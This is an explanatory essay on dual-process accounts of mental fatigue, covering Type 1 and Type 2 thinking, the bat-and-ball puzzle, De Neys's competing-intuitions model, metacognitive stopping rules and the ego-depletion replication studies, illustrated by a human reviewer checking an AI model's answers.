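# Dual-process accounts of mental fatigue in long judgement tasks

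## What are the two kinds of thinking, and what is supposed to wear out?

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into two kinds, one quick and undemanding, the other slow and effortful. Psychologists began building them in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why intuition and logic pull people towards different answers, and many people now use them to explain how a long day affects judgement. Suppose a reviewer has worked from nine in the morning until three in the afternoon without a real break, checking an AI model's answers for errors of fact or logic and marking each one sound or flawed. A common prediction is that by three the reviewer will be skimming, and will pass an answer because it is neatly laid out, where at nine they would have redone the arithmetic. This prediction depends on several separate assumptions about what careful checking consists of and which part of it wears out.

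Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish two types of thinking by their demand on working memory, the small mental workspace in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds at a time. Type 1 thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, makes little demand on it and, once triggered, runs to completion without supervision. Type 2 thinking needs working memory, and people use it to keep a supposition apart from what they actually believe, as when they suppose a date is wrong and work out what else in the answer would then have to be wrong. Popular books say "System 1" and "System 2", but Evans and Stanovich dropped those labels because they suggest two single systems in the brain, when Type 1 covers many different processes, from emotional reactions to skills that practice has made automatic. In the abstract of a May 2026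 talk, *Dual Processes and Metacognition in Reasoning*, the speaker still ranks their account as arguably the most advanced of its kind.

Speed and accuracy are not part of the definition of either type. Type 1 thinking is usually fast and often gives the wrong answer in laboratory puzzles, while Type 2 thinking is usually slow and more often right. Evans and Stanovich treat these features only as typical of each type, and they consider it a fallacy to infer the type from speed or error. For example, a reviewer who speeds up after lunch may have stopped deliberating or may have got better at the job.

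### The bat and the ball

The standard illustration is a puzzle that *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) made famous. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of "10 cents". That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

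The algebra is easy, which is why the puzzle is useful. People fail it because an answer is already there and nothing prompts them to check it. Frederick had several reasons for thinking that "10 cents" comes first even to people who end up right. In the margins of the test papers he found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the puzzle, whereas those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had felt the pull of the wrong answer themselves. And people did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. The structure is the same and the numbers are uglier, but no ready-made answer springs to mind, so people work it out. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

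Frederick gave this puzzle and two like it, in a short questionnaire, to 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates. A third got none right, and 17% got all three. Andrew Meyer and Frederick later ran 59 more studies, and in one version they printed the answer below the question and asked people to type it in. The forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reports that 23% still got it wrong. Some of them may not have been reading, but Meyer concludes, in an account from CUHK Business School, that first conclusions can be "very sticky" even when simple logic contradicts them. People make many such errors when they are fresh, so an error in the sixth hour is evidence of fatigue only if the same person would have caught it in the first.

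The puzzle also makes the two types look tidier than they are. If wrong answers came from not bothering to think, people who took longer should do clearly better. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 undergraduates on Frederick's three puzzles and found only a weak link between time and accuracy. On two of the three, the correct answers did not take reliably longer than the tempting wrong ones. They suggest why the link might break: numerate people can calculate quickly, some people try hard but lack the arithmetic, and others spend their time building a case for the answer they started with. There is a more awkward finding still. In a review of recent work, Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe an experiment in which most people who solved such a puzzle after reflection had already solved it when they had to answer under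 extreme time pressure or with their memory occupied. For them deliberation confirmed a good intuition. (What sets deliberation going in the first place is a question for the next section.)

### Shortcuts that work

A heuristic is a shortcut that answers a question from a few easy cues instead of a full evaluation. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) describes heuristics as efficient processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Because people can apply a shortcut deliberately, heuristic use overlaps with Type 1 thinking but is not identical to it, though much writing on fatigue treats the two as the same.

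A shortcut can ignore most of the evidence and still be right. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked people to choose the better of two stocks on the advice of four experts with known track records. In one problem, the first expert, right 87 times in 100, expects both stocks to do well. The second, also right 87 times in 100, favours stock A. The third (76 in 100) and the fourth (60 in 100) favour stock B. Someone using a heuristic called take-the-best goes through the experts from most to least reliable and follows the first one who favours one stock over the other. Here, that person chooses A without considering the third and fourth experts' advice.

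If the experts err independently, the full calculation compares odds of 87 to 13 for A, about 6.7 to 1, with combined odds for B of 76 to 24 times 60 to 40, about 4.8 to 1. A wins here too. A different shortcut, counting the favourable forecasts, wrongly picks B by three to two.

The accuracy of a heuristic depends on whether its cue fits the problem. *Homo Heuristicus*, a review by Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, collects cases in which less information and less computation give better judgements than more. Evans and Stanovich, on the other side of a long dispute with Gigerenzer, accept that intuition does well in what they call a benign environment, one with useful cues that a person has practised using. An environment is hostile when it has no such cues, or when others, such as advertisers, have learned which cues people respond to and arrange them for their own advantage.

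In work like the reviewer's, "messy means suspect" is a decent rule if messy answers really do contain more mistakes. It is worthless if the model writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones, but a reviewer who relies on it will feel just as confident.

### The claim in four steps

Put in these terms, the claim that long evaluation wears people down is a chain:

1. Careful evaluation needs Type 2 thinking.
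2. Type 2 thinking becomes scarcer or costlier with use.
3. People then rely more on Type 1 thinking.
4. Their judgements become less accurate.

Some of the best support for the general picture comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. One argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, yet 71% of people accepted the argument as valid in experiments that Evans and Stanovich summarise. Only 56% accepted a valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

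When experimenters hurried people or gave them something to remember while they reasoned, belief bias grew and logical accuracy fell. People's errors leaned towards the believable answer. Evans and Stanovich point out that if the extra burden had merely made the task harder, people should have guessed, and their errors should have scattered. The lean towards believable answers is what we would expect if the burden limited Type 2 thinking and people relied on Type 1 thinking instead. But a deadline or a memory task imposed that limit within minutes, and these experiments don't show that hours of Type 2 thinking would have the same effect.

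Each step can fail even if the others hold. The first fails when practice has made the check automatic. A reviewer who has seen many botched unit conversions may notice the next one without deliberate effort, so a shortage of Type 2 thinking would matter little for that kind of error. Even on unfamiliar reasoning problems, people may depend on Type 2 thinking less than the belief-bias results suggest. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, a recent article on dual-process research, time pressure and memory load reduce analytic answers only slightly.

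The second step contains two claims that people often confuse. "Scarcer" means that the tired reviewer cannot think as hard as before, while "costlier" means that they can, but want more in return for doing it. It is also unclear what is supposed to run short. Wim De Neys argues in *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* that deliberation has at least four functions: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulating the process of thinking. A reviewer might lose the habit of doubting a first impression and still be able to work through a proof once doubt has arisen. Even if both claims are false, a reviewer who stops deliberating for another reason, such as wanting to go home, will still make the mistakes that the rest of the chain predicts.

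People who find thinking more effortful may switch to Type 1 thinking, but they can also slow down, leave hard items for later, or make the extra effort. They can also keep deliberating less thoroughly, which still counts as Type 2 thinking because Evans and Stanovich allow it to range from slow and careful to quick and casual.

Forst and Glöckner's results make this last possibility hard to dismiss. They told 67 people to choose between the stocks spontaneously and 61 to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took longer and chose better, but the same model best explained most people's choices in both groups. In that model, people weigh all the evidence in parallel until one option wins out. Forst and Glöckner took this as a sign that intuition and deliberation may be settings of one mechanism. A sceptic could reply that the experts' forecasts all appeared on one screen, which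 suits quick weighing better than checking a long argument does. Still, if Forst and Glöckner are right about tasks like the reviewer's, a tired person does the same kind of thinking with less double-checking, because there is no second kind to switch to.

The last step fails when the shortcut is as good as the full evaluation, or when deliberation was itself causing mistakes. Ball and Richardson describe an example of the latter. People read a personality sketch of a man drawn from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and have to say which he is. The textbook advice is to remember that lawyers vastly outnumber engineers. The experimenters then added that the interviewers had picked two lawyers and two engineers, which makes the original numbers irrelevant. Many people still applied the textbook rule, and would have done better with less of that kind of thinking.

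Whether accuracy falls also depends on how it is measured. A default is the answer a person gives most often, or gives when not looking closely. For a reviewer, it is usually "sound". If 95 of every 100 answers under review are sound, a reviewer who approves them all is right 95% of the time but misses every faulty one. Reviewers can therefore give more default answers late in the day without becoming less accurate, so a steady accuracy score does not prove that they are still checking.

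### Fatigue and its look-alikes

Three terms recur in this research. Mental fatigue is the state that follows prolonged mental effort. It can show in how people feel, how they perform or what they choose, and a change in one need not come with a change in the others. Ego depletion is the hypothesis that exerting self-control temporarily leaves less of it for the next task. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row lowers the quality of the later ones. Nobody doubts that people get mentally tired, but either of these hypotheses could be false. A separate section covers the experiments on depletion.

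These accounts all concern time on task, meaning how long a person has worked at something without a real break. By three o'clock, a reviewer who started at nine has spent longer on the task, but it is also later in the day, and alertness rises and falls with the time of day whether or not anyone is working. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to start some people at nine and others at noon, or compare people just before and just after a break. Sleep loss can also confuse the results, because a reviewer who slept four hours begins the shift impaired, and the impairment may grow as the shift goes on, which can be mistaken for an effect of time on task.

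Boredom is harder to separate from fatigue because it also builds up with time on task. But it depends more on how dull the work is than on how hard it is. A reviewer may be bored after twenty minutes of easy answers and absorbed after three hours of difficult ones. If boredom causes a lapse, a change of material should help even without rest. A study that uses only one monotonous task cannot distinguish boredom from fatigue.

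Momentary mental load is the demand on a person's working memory at a given moment, such as having to remember a phone number or keep a very long answer in mind. It can arise in the first minute and should ease once the demand is gone, whereas fatigue from hours of work should outlast the current item. If the hardest answers come at the end of the reviewer's queue, load alone could make the afternoon's judgements look worse than the morning's.

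## What decides when deliberate thinking starts and stops?

If tired people rely more on Type 1 thinking, they must be changing how they decide whether to accept their first impression of each item. Psychologists have proposed three main models of this decision. They developed these models to explain mistakes on short puzzles rather than fatigue, so any prediction about a tired reviewer is an inference from the model.

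### Intuition first, deliberation if needed

Most dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, have favoured a default-interventionist model, in which Type 1 thinking supplies an answer by default and Type 2 thinking may then intervene to check and replace it. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of a game in which drawing a red marble wins a prize. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, but people often choose the large tray because nine reds look better than one. On the default-interventionist account, people who choose correctly were also drawn to the large tray at first, but then compared the fractions.

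This model easily accommodates the popular explanation of fatigue, that a tired reviewer intervenes less often and so lets more first impressions through unchecked. But it also has to explain what prompts a person to intervene. The usual answer is that Type 2 thinking monitors intuitive answers and intervenes when one of them conflicts with the considered answer. De Neys argues that this is circular, because a person would have to work out the considered answer before noticing the conflict, yet the conflict is supposed to trigger that work.

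Some theorists propose that a low-effort form of deliberation monitors for conflict between intuitive and deliberate answers. But if low-effort deliberation can find the right answer, the more effortful kind is unnecessary, and if it can't, it won't detect the conflict either. Others propose a third system to compare the two answers, but it has nothing to compare until deliberation has produced one. A theorist could also abandon the idea of an internal switch and hold that people deliberate only when no answer comes to mind or when something external prompts them, such as an instruction or surprising feedback. De Neys accepts that this view is coherent, but it doesn't explain how people catch mistakes unprompted, which is most of a reviewer's job.

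### Both kinds at once

In the parallel models that Epstein and Sloman put forward in the 1990s, both types of thinking start on every problem, so no mechanism is needed to decide whether to deliberate. De Neys objects that this would waste a lot of effort, because people would deliberate every time even though the quick answer is often right. Disagreement between the two answers is also a problem. If the quick answer has to wait for the slow one, people can never respond fast, and if it doesn't wait, the slow one comes too late to correct it.

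In a parallel model, fatigue could not stop deliberation from starting, but it could make deliberation slower or weaker, or make the reviewer less willing to wait for it. If unwillingness to wait were the only problem, software that locked the "sound" button for thirty seconds should restore much of the lost accuracy. In the default-interventionist model, the delay might not help, because the reviewer might not deliberate during it.

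### Competing intuitions

De Neys traces the circularity to the assumption, called exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce certain answers. The problem is easier to solve without this assumption. Adults studied fractions for years at school, so the small tray may also appeal to them intuitively, though less strongly. The conflict between the two intuitions can then signal that something is wrong before any deliberation begins.

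In De Neys's model every intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which can grow, peak and decay. If I1 and I2 are the strengths of two competing intuitions, the uncertainty U is

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

so the closer the two strengths, the greater the uncertainty. Type 1 processes track U continuously and without effort. When U rises above a threshold, d, deliberation starts, and it works by changing the strengths, for instance when a person suppresses one intuition or finds an argument for the other. When U falls below d again, deliberation stops.

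Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is checking an AI model's summary of some accounts. The summary looks tidy, which gives the reviewer an intuition of strength 0.8 that it is sound, but one total seems too large, which gives an intuition of strength 0.5 that it is flawed. U is then 1 − (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.7. If d is 0.6, U is above it and the reviewer starts checking in detail. The reviewer finds that the total is wrong, so "sound" falls to 0.2, "flawed" rises to 0.9 and U falls to 0.3. The reviewer then stops and flags the answer. Checking can also raise U, for instance when a reviewer looks for a reason to trust the answer and finds none.

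If only one intuition comes to mind, U is 1 minus its strength. A wrong answer with no visible flaw might evoke only "sound", with strength 0.9, so U would be 0.1 and even a fresh reviewer would pass it. If nothing comes to mind, U is 1 and the person has to deliberate.

De Neys thinks the formula is probably too simple. Two weak intuitions of 0.1 each give the same U as two strong ones of 0.9 each, though a conflict between weak intuitions hardly seems worth deliberating over. Multiplying U by both strengths could fix this, since it gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But it also gives zero when no intuition comes to mind, which is when U should be highest under the model.

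### Answering twice

Much of the case against exclusivity comes from experiments like the one Ball and Richardson describe, in which people answer each problem twice, first under time pressure, often while holding something in memory, and then with unlimited time. If exclusivity held, people who finish with the right answer should usually have started with the wrong one.

*Fast logic* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments of this kind. According to a summary in The Psychologist, people gave a wrong first answer and stuck to it in about half of cases. In about 10% they corrected a wrong first answer, and in about 30% they were right from the start. So about a quarter of the correct final answers came from deliberation correcting a wrong first answer. Researchers outside De Neys's group have reported similar results. Thompson and colleagues (2018) describe experiments by Newman,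 Gibb and Thompson in which people gave answers in line with logic and probability under a very tight deadline.

Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, applied the method to a much simpler task. In their first study, 50 adults saw colour words in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and had to report the ink colour and ignore the word. They had to give their first answer within 750 milliseconds while remembering six digits. This deadline was tight, because 25 other people answering without a memory task had averaged 755 milliseconds when word and ink matched and 893 when they clashed. When people's final answer on a clashing item was right, their first answer had often been right too, even though textbooks treat this task as a test of effortful control.

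People may have deliberated briefly before the deadline. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how short a deadline or how heavy a cognitive load prevents deliberation. But tighter deadlines and heavier loads have typically left the results unchanged.

Deliberation is still useful. De Neys cites a large study in which limits on deliberation cut accuracy across a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%, and takes it to show how much people can do without deliberating. But the drop also means that about one in six correct answers was lost, which might matter more to an employer.

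The experiments also tend to use problems whose principles most adults have already practised. De Neys accepts that people still have to deliberate when practice has not made an answer automatic. To work out 220 × 30, for example, most people multiply 22 by 3, keep the 66 in mind and put back the two zeros. Much of a reviewer's work also takes several steps, such as following an unfamiliar derivation or recomputing a total. Accuracy on these items still depends on effort, whereas a practised reviewer spots a botched unit conversion at once.

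Quick correct answers may also be less useful than slow ones. People who answered correctly at once often struggled to explain their answers, and typically could do so only after deliberating. Some researchers suspect that quick "logical" answers depend on surface features that usually accompany valid arguments, not on validity. A reviewer who relied on such features would struggle to write the note explaining what is wrong.

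People who answer wrongly often seem to sense that something is wrong. In a control version of the marble problem, the large tray holds 11 red marbles instead of nine, so the number of reds and the odds both favour it. People who wrongly pick the large tray in the original version tend to be slower and less confident than people who rightly pick it in the control version. Some studies haven't found this difference, but where it appears, it suggests that people sensed a problem and didn't act on it.

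### Confidence as the stopping rule

Researchers who study metacognition, or how people monitor and control their own thinking, reply that they had already described the switch. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, point to Ackerman and Thompson's (2017) meta-reasoning framework. In this framework, an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness. People usually accept the answer with little analysis when the feeling is strong, and are more likely to deliberate when it is weak. The feeling depends partly on how easily the answer came and whether a competing answer also came to mind.

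Newman and Thompson add that people can feel sure that something is wrong. You may not know the capital of Botswana, for example, but you know it isn't Edinburgh. Newman and Thompson think De Neys's model can't account for this. De Neys replies that it can, because "Edinburgh" would have a very low strength, so U would be high and the person would start searching. De Neys also objects that ease of processing isn't enough to explain the switch, because it leaves open why the wrong tray feels less easy to choose when there is no external sign of a problem. Competing intuitions would explain that, and they are compatible with a feeling of rightness.

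The metacognitive researchers have the more developed account of stopping. In De Neys's basic model, people deliberate for as long as U stays above the threshold, so someone who can't resolve a conflict would never stop. De Neys suggests that the pull of other tasks might eventually end deliberation, but doesn't specify how. In *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023) offer the diminishing criterion model, which has two stopping rules. People stop when they are as confident in an answer as they want to be, and the confidence they want falls as time passes. They also stop when they reach the time limit they have set for the item. A reviewer might insist on being 90% sure in the first minute, settle for 70% by the fifth, and at the sixth mark the item "unsure" or ask a colleague.

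The criterion drops as a person works on a single item, even when the person is fresh. Fatigue would have to add something to this, perhaps a lower starting criterion, a faster drop or a shorter time limit. Ackerman and Morsanyi make no such claim about fatigue in their commentary. Alternatively, by the hundredth answer in the same format, the reviewer may find the format easier to read. If that ease strengthens the feeling of rightness, the reviewer will check less without being tired.

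### Where fatigue could enter

In the earlier example of the tidy summary with the suspicious total, "sound" has a strength of 0.8, "flawed" 0.5, and U is 0.7. Hours of work might raise the threshold d from 0.6 to 0.75. The reviewer would then feel the same doubt as in the morning but accept the answer without checking it. Because d also determines when deliberation stops, a higher threshold would shorten any checking that did begin. De Neys doesn't discuss fatigue, but *When a thinker does not want to think* (2023), a commentary on the model, suggests that motivation can affect the threshold, and a tired reviewer may well be less motivated.

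The threshold could also stay the same while the reviewer gets worse at detecting conflict. If the oversized total now evokes "flawed" at only 0.3, U falls to 0.5 and deliberation never starts. The reviewer's log would look the same as if the threshold had risen, with a quick "sound" for a flawed answer. Confidence ratings might distinguish the two cases, because De Neys assumes that people feel uncertainty consciously and can report it. A reviewer whose threshold has risen should still report some doubt, while one who no longer notices the conflict should feel confident.

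Alternatively, deliberation may start on time but go badly. A reviewer who loses track halfway through a recalculation gets no clear result, so the two intuitions stay close and U stays high. This predicts that tired reviewers will slow down, at least until they give up. A study designed to detect only faster, more careless answers would miss this slowdown.

The model is less helpful if fatigue weakens every intuition. If both strengths are halved, to 0.4 and 0.25, the basic formula raises U to 0.85, so the tired reviewer should deliberate more. The multiplied version lowers U from 0.28 to 0.085, so the reviewer should deliberate less. Until researchers settle on a formula, either result would be consistent with the model.

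### What if there is only one kind of thinking?

Some psychologists think it is a mistake to look for a switch between two kinds of thinking. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that the question arises only because theorists posited two systems and then had to connect them. Citing Keren and Schul's 2009 critique of two-system theories, among others, they say nobody has shown that speed, effort and intention go together closely enough to mark out two kinds of process. Some fast processes are intentional, and some effortful ones start spontaneously. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, also see little reason to keep the distinction, and would treat reasoning as a decision that draws on several cues.

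Melnikoff and Bargh prefer models in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in a given situation. Such a model needs no switch to start or stop deliberate thinking, because the amount of effort goes up or down. It also suggests another explanation, besides fatigue, for why people check less carefully over time, though Melnikoff and Bargh don't draw this inference. A reviewer who has recomputed fifty totals and found them all correct has learned that recomputing rarely finds an error, and may stop doing it while still perfectly alert.

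The most direct evidence for a single process comes from Forst and Glöckner's stock-picking experiment, in which each person solved 60 problems. The reflective group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice and chose the statistically better stock 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the spontaneous group. If reflection brought in a different kind of thinking, more people in the reflective group should have followed step-by-step rules, such as adding up the forecasts one by one.

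Forst and Glöckner tested three such rules against a network model. In the network, experts and stocks are linked points that excite or inhibit one another, and activity passes between them until the network settles on one stock. On choices held back from the fitting, the network was the best model for 74% of the spontaneous group and 66% of the reflective group. The small drop is in the direction expected if there are two types of thinking, but it was well within chance. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized shift between strategies but not a small one. Response times also fit the network better. People took longer when the experts disagreed, although the number of forecasts never changed, whereas someone adding up the forecasts one by one should take about the same time on every problem.

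Fatigue could act on the network through a setting called P. An expert who is right with probability v gets a weight of (v − 0.5) raised to the power P, so a higher P favours the more reliable experts. The average P was 1.97 in the reflective group and 1.70 in the spontaneous group. At the higher value, an expert who is right 87 times in 100 counts about 13 times as much as one who is right 60 times in 100, and at the lower value about 9 times as much. The difference between the groups was not significant after Forst and Glöckner corrected for multiple tests. If the difference is real, though, a tired person might weigh strong and weak evidence too similarly without changing the way they think.

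A second study from Cologne, *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In it, 249 people worked on 250 similar problems and made 16 choices between gambles. People who scored higher on Frederick's puzzles chose more rationally, yet the same network model best explained both high and low scorers. But neither study used problems designed to mislead, whereas a reviewer's hardest items are wrong answers that look right. Forst and Glöckner also acknowledge that tasks with a sequence of effortful steps may involve a different process.

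De Neys defends the distinction between intuition and deliberation because it helps researchers organise their thinking, but agrees that no evidence shows a difference in kind. The reply to Melnikoff and Bargh is that even if thinking is a single process that varies only in intensity, something still has to determine when a person puts in more effort and when they ease off. Evans and Stanovich have a separate defence against the complaint about mismatched features, because they define the two types by working memory alone.

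De Neys is right that even if there is only one process, we still need to explain how people decide when to try harder. The fatigue claim also survives in a weaker form, because a tired reviewer may still stop sooner or give a telling detail too little weight, and either could lower accuracy. But there would be no separate intuitive mode to fall back on, with its own characteristic mistakes. Mistakes that favour the tidy answer would not be evidence for such a mode, because a single process that stops early will also favour whatever made the strongest first impression. A better test would fit the same models to the same people when they are fresh and again after hours of work, whereas Forst and Glöckner's experiment lasted about twenty minutes.

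## Does self-control run down with use?

According to the strength model, self-control works like a muscle. People have a limited supply of it, use some whenever they control themselves, and then do worse at the next task that needs it. A reviewer who stops checking answers by three o'clock may have run low. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) defines self-control broadly, as the capacity to change a habitual response, control impulses and act at will. That covers doubting an answer that looks right, ignoring a phone and staying polite to an irritating colleague. The model's boldest claim is that all of these draw on the same supply, so a reviewer who spends the morning ignoring the phone should be worse at doubting answers in the afternoon. The strength model is the "scarcer" version of the second step in the four-step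 claim about long evaluation.

### Two tasks in a row

Roy Baumeister and three colleagues published the founding experiments in 1998. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) explain that the team chose the name "ego depletion" in homage to Freud, who had proposed that the self consists partly of energy. In the best-known experiment, students who had skipped a meal sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. The experimenters told some of them to eat radishes but no cookies, and others to eat the cookies. A third group skipped the food stage. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or retracing a line, not knowing that the task was impossible. Students who had resisted the cookies gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who had eaten them and 21 for the third group.

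The other experiments used different pairs of tasks. In one, people who hid their feelings during an emotional film later solved fewer anagrams than people who let their feelings show.

Hundreds of studies have since used this two-task design. Researchers randomly assign people to a first task that demands self-control or to an easier one, then give everyone the same second task. If the people who had the demanding task do worse on the second, researchers call the difference a depletion effect. Using two unlike tasks is a strength of the design, because people can't already be bored with the second task when they start it. But the design tests the theory only if both tasks require self-control, and researchers have often had little more than intuition to judge whether they do. Lurquin and Miyake (2017), in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, argue that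 the field has a conceptual crisis as well as a replication crisis, and that larger replications alone won't resolve the conceptual one.

### How large is the effect?

*Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), a meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues, pooled 198 tests from 83 published studies. The average effect was d = 0.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the depleted group would do worse about 67 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

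The average effect in published studies will be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Hagger and colleagues calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments averaging no effect to bring their average down to zero, and thought it very unlikely that enough existed. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, replied that this calculation rests on unrealistic assumptions. They had tried and failed to produce the effect, and had consulted Hagger and colleagues' meta-analysis for advice on designing a better experiment.

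They found too many successes in it. Of the 198 tests, 151 were statistically significant. Even if the effect was as large as the published studies suggested, experiments of that size should have detected it only 55% to 63% of the time, which would give about 109 to 125 significant results. The smaller studies also found larger effects. Small studies are noisier, but noise should push results down as often as up, so small and large studies should agree on average. Carter and McCullough fitted a line to the relationship:

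d = −0.10 + 2.72 × SE

SE is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise a study is. It is roughly 0.3 for a study of 45 people and 0.2 for a study of 100, so the line predicts effects of 0.72 and 0.44 respectively. An infinitely large study would have a standard error of zero and a predicted effect of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from no effect in these data.

Carter and McCullough acknowledge that this method tends to underestimate real effects. A variant designed for real effects put this one at 0.25, and an older technique, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, lowered the uncorrected estimate only to 0.48. They preferred the estimate near zero because they followed a rule of using the variant only when the original line can rule out zero. The rule had done well on antidepressant trials, where the method corrected the published effect of 0.41 to 0.29, close to the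 0.31 found in the complete set of trials registered with the US drug regulator.

Cunningham and Baumeister (2016), in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, objected to the sampling of studies and the interpretation of statistics in the sceptical meta-analyses. But no correction can recover unreported experiments, so to settle the matter researchers needed new experiments with large samples and plans fixed in advance.

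### Replications in many laboratories

Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis led the first big replication attempt, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), which tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. The two had themselves reported the medium-sized effect of 0.62, as they recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016). People watched words appear on a screen and pressed a key when they saw the letter "e", but the depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was close by. Everyone then did a second computer task, picking the odd digit out of three while ignoring its position.

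The depletion effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Discover Magazine reported that two laboratories found a significant depletion effect and a third found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister complains that the organisers rejected every procedure he suggested because they wanted something simple and quick, preferably on a computer. He argues that a short first task won't tire anyone much, just as waking ten minutes early does less harm than losing four hours of sleep. Baumeister and Vohs had approved the task the organisers used. In a reply quoted in Discover Magazine's *The end of ego depletion theory*, they said they felt pressured to suggest something and never meant to endorse it as "a definitive test". They promised a multi-site replication of their own.

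Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2018), in *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, reanalysed data on more than 2,000 people from an earlier collaboration. People who had first done a task meant to deplete self-control, naming ink colours while ignoring the words, persisted just as long at anagrams as people who hadn't.

Vohs and Brandon Schmeichel, both established depletion researchers, designed their study so that people who believed in depletion would accept the result. Experts on depletion nominated the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 of them, people spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" in a text, which built up a habit, and then eight minutes on a second page, where the depletion group had a new rule to leave some of the letters alone. Everyone then tried to trace three figures, two of which were impossible to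 trace, much as participants had in 1998. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, either freely or without using any word that contained an A or an N. They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The overall effect was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. On the tracing task, the depletion group tried for nearly 17 minutes and gave up 27 seconds sooner than the control group. In the radish experiment, the gap had been more than ten minutes.

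Vohs and colleagues also compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of an effect of around 0.30, about midway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect. That is moderate evidence against the second hypothesis, but we can conclude less from it about a very small effect, which neither hypothesis described. Following rules set in advance, Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of the participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. When they included everyone, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, though the two hypotheses now explained the data about equally well.

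Baumeister argues that failed replications usually didn't deplete anyone, so they don't test the theory. The 36-laboratory data partly support this. People in the depletion group found the first task much more effortful (d = 1.64) and frustrating (d = 1.14) than the other group did, but they rated their fatigue at only 3.3 on a seven-point scale, against 2.9 in the other group. If depletion follows from exerting self-control, as the original theory held, this was a fair test and the theory did badly, but if depletion requires people to feel tired, the test was weak. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, think the study doesn't settle the question.

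The depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. This may not support Baumeister, because people rated how tiring the first task had been only after finishing the second. Those who had struggled with the second may have remembered the first as more exhausting than it was.

### A longer first task

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the first tasks in earlier studies had been too weak. They had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding antisaccade task, in which something flashes on one side of the screen and the person has to look the other way, against a strong reflex to look at the flash. The participants then did a Go/No-Go task, pressing a key for most items and holding back for a few. Across 14 laboratory and online samples, totalling 2,078 people, the researchers found effects of d = 0.31 to 0.35. The samples agreed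 closely, and the data were more than 700 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none. With an effect of this size, in a random pair of one depleted and one non-depleted person, the depleted person would do worse about 59 times in 100.

The 36-laboratory study differs from the earlier studies most obviously in length. Its first tasks lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and at most eight of those minutes were harder for the depletion group. Difficulty matters too, but the same study suggests that it isn't enough by itself. Writing without A or N felt much harder than writing freely (d = 3.09), while the complicated letter rule felt only moderately harder than the simple one (d = 0.46). Yet the writing had no detectable effect on the second task (d = 0.01), and the effect of the letter rule was, if anything, slightly larger (d = 0.12). The difference between these effects could easily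 be chance, and the second tasks differed as well. Still, there is no sign that five very hard minutes deplete people more than eight mildly hard ones. A direct test would give people the same first task for 5, 15 or 40 minutes and keep everything else the same.

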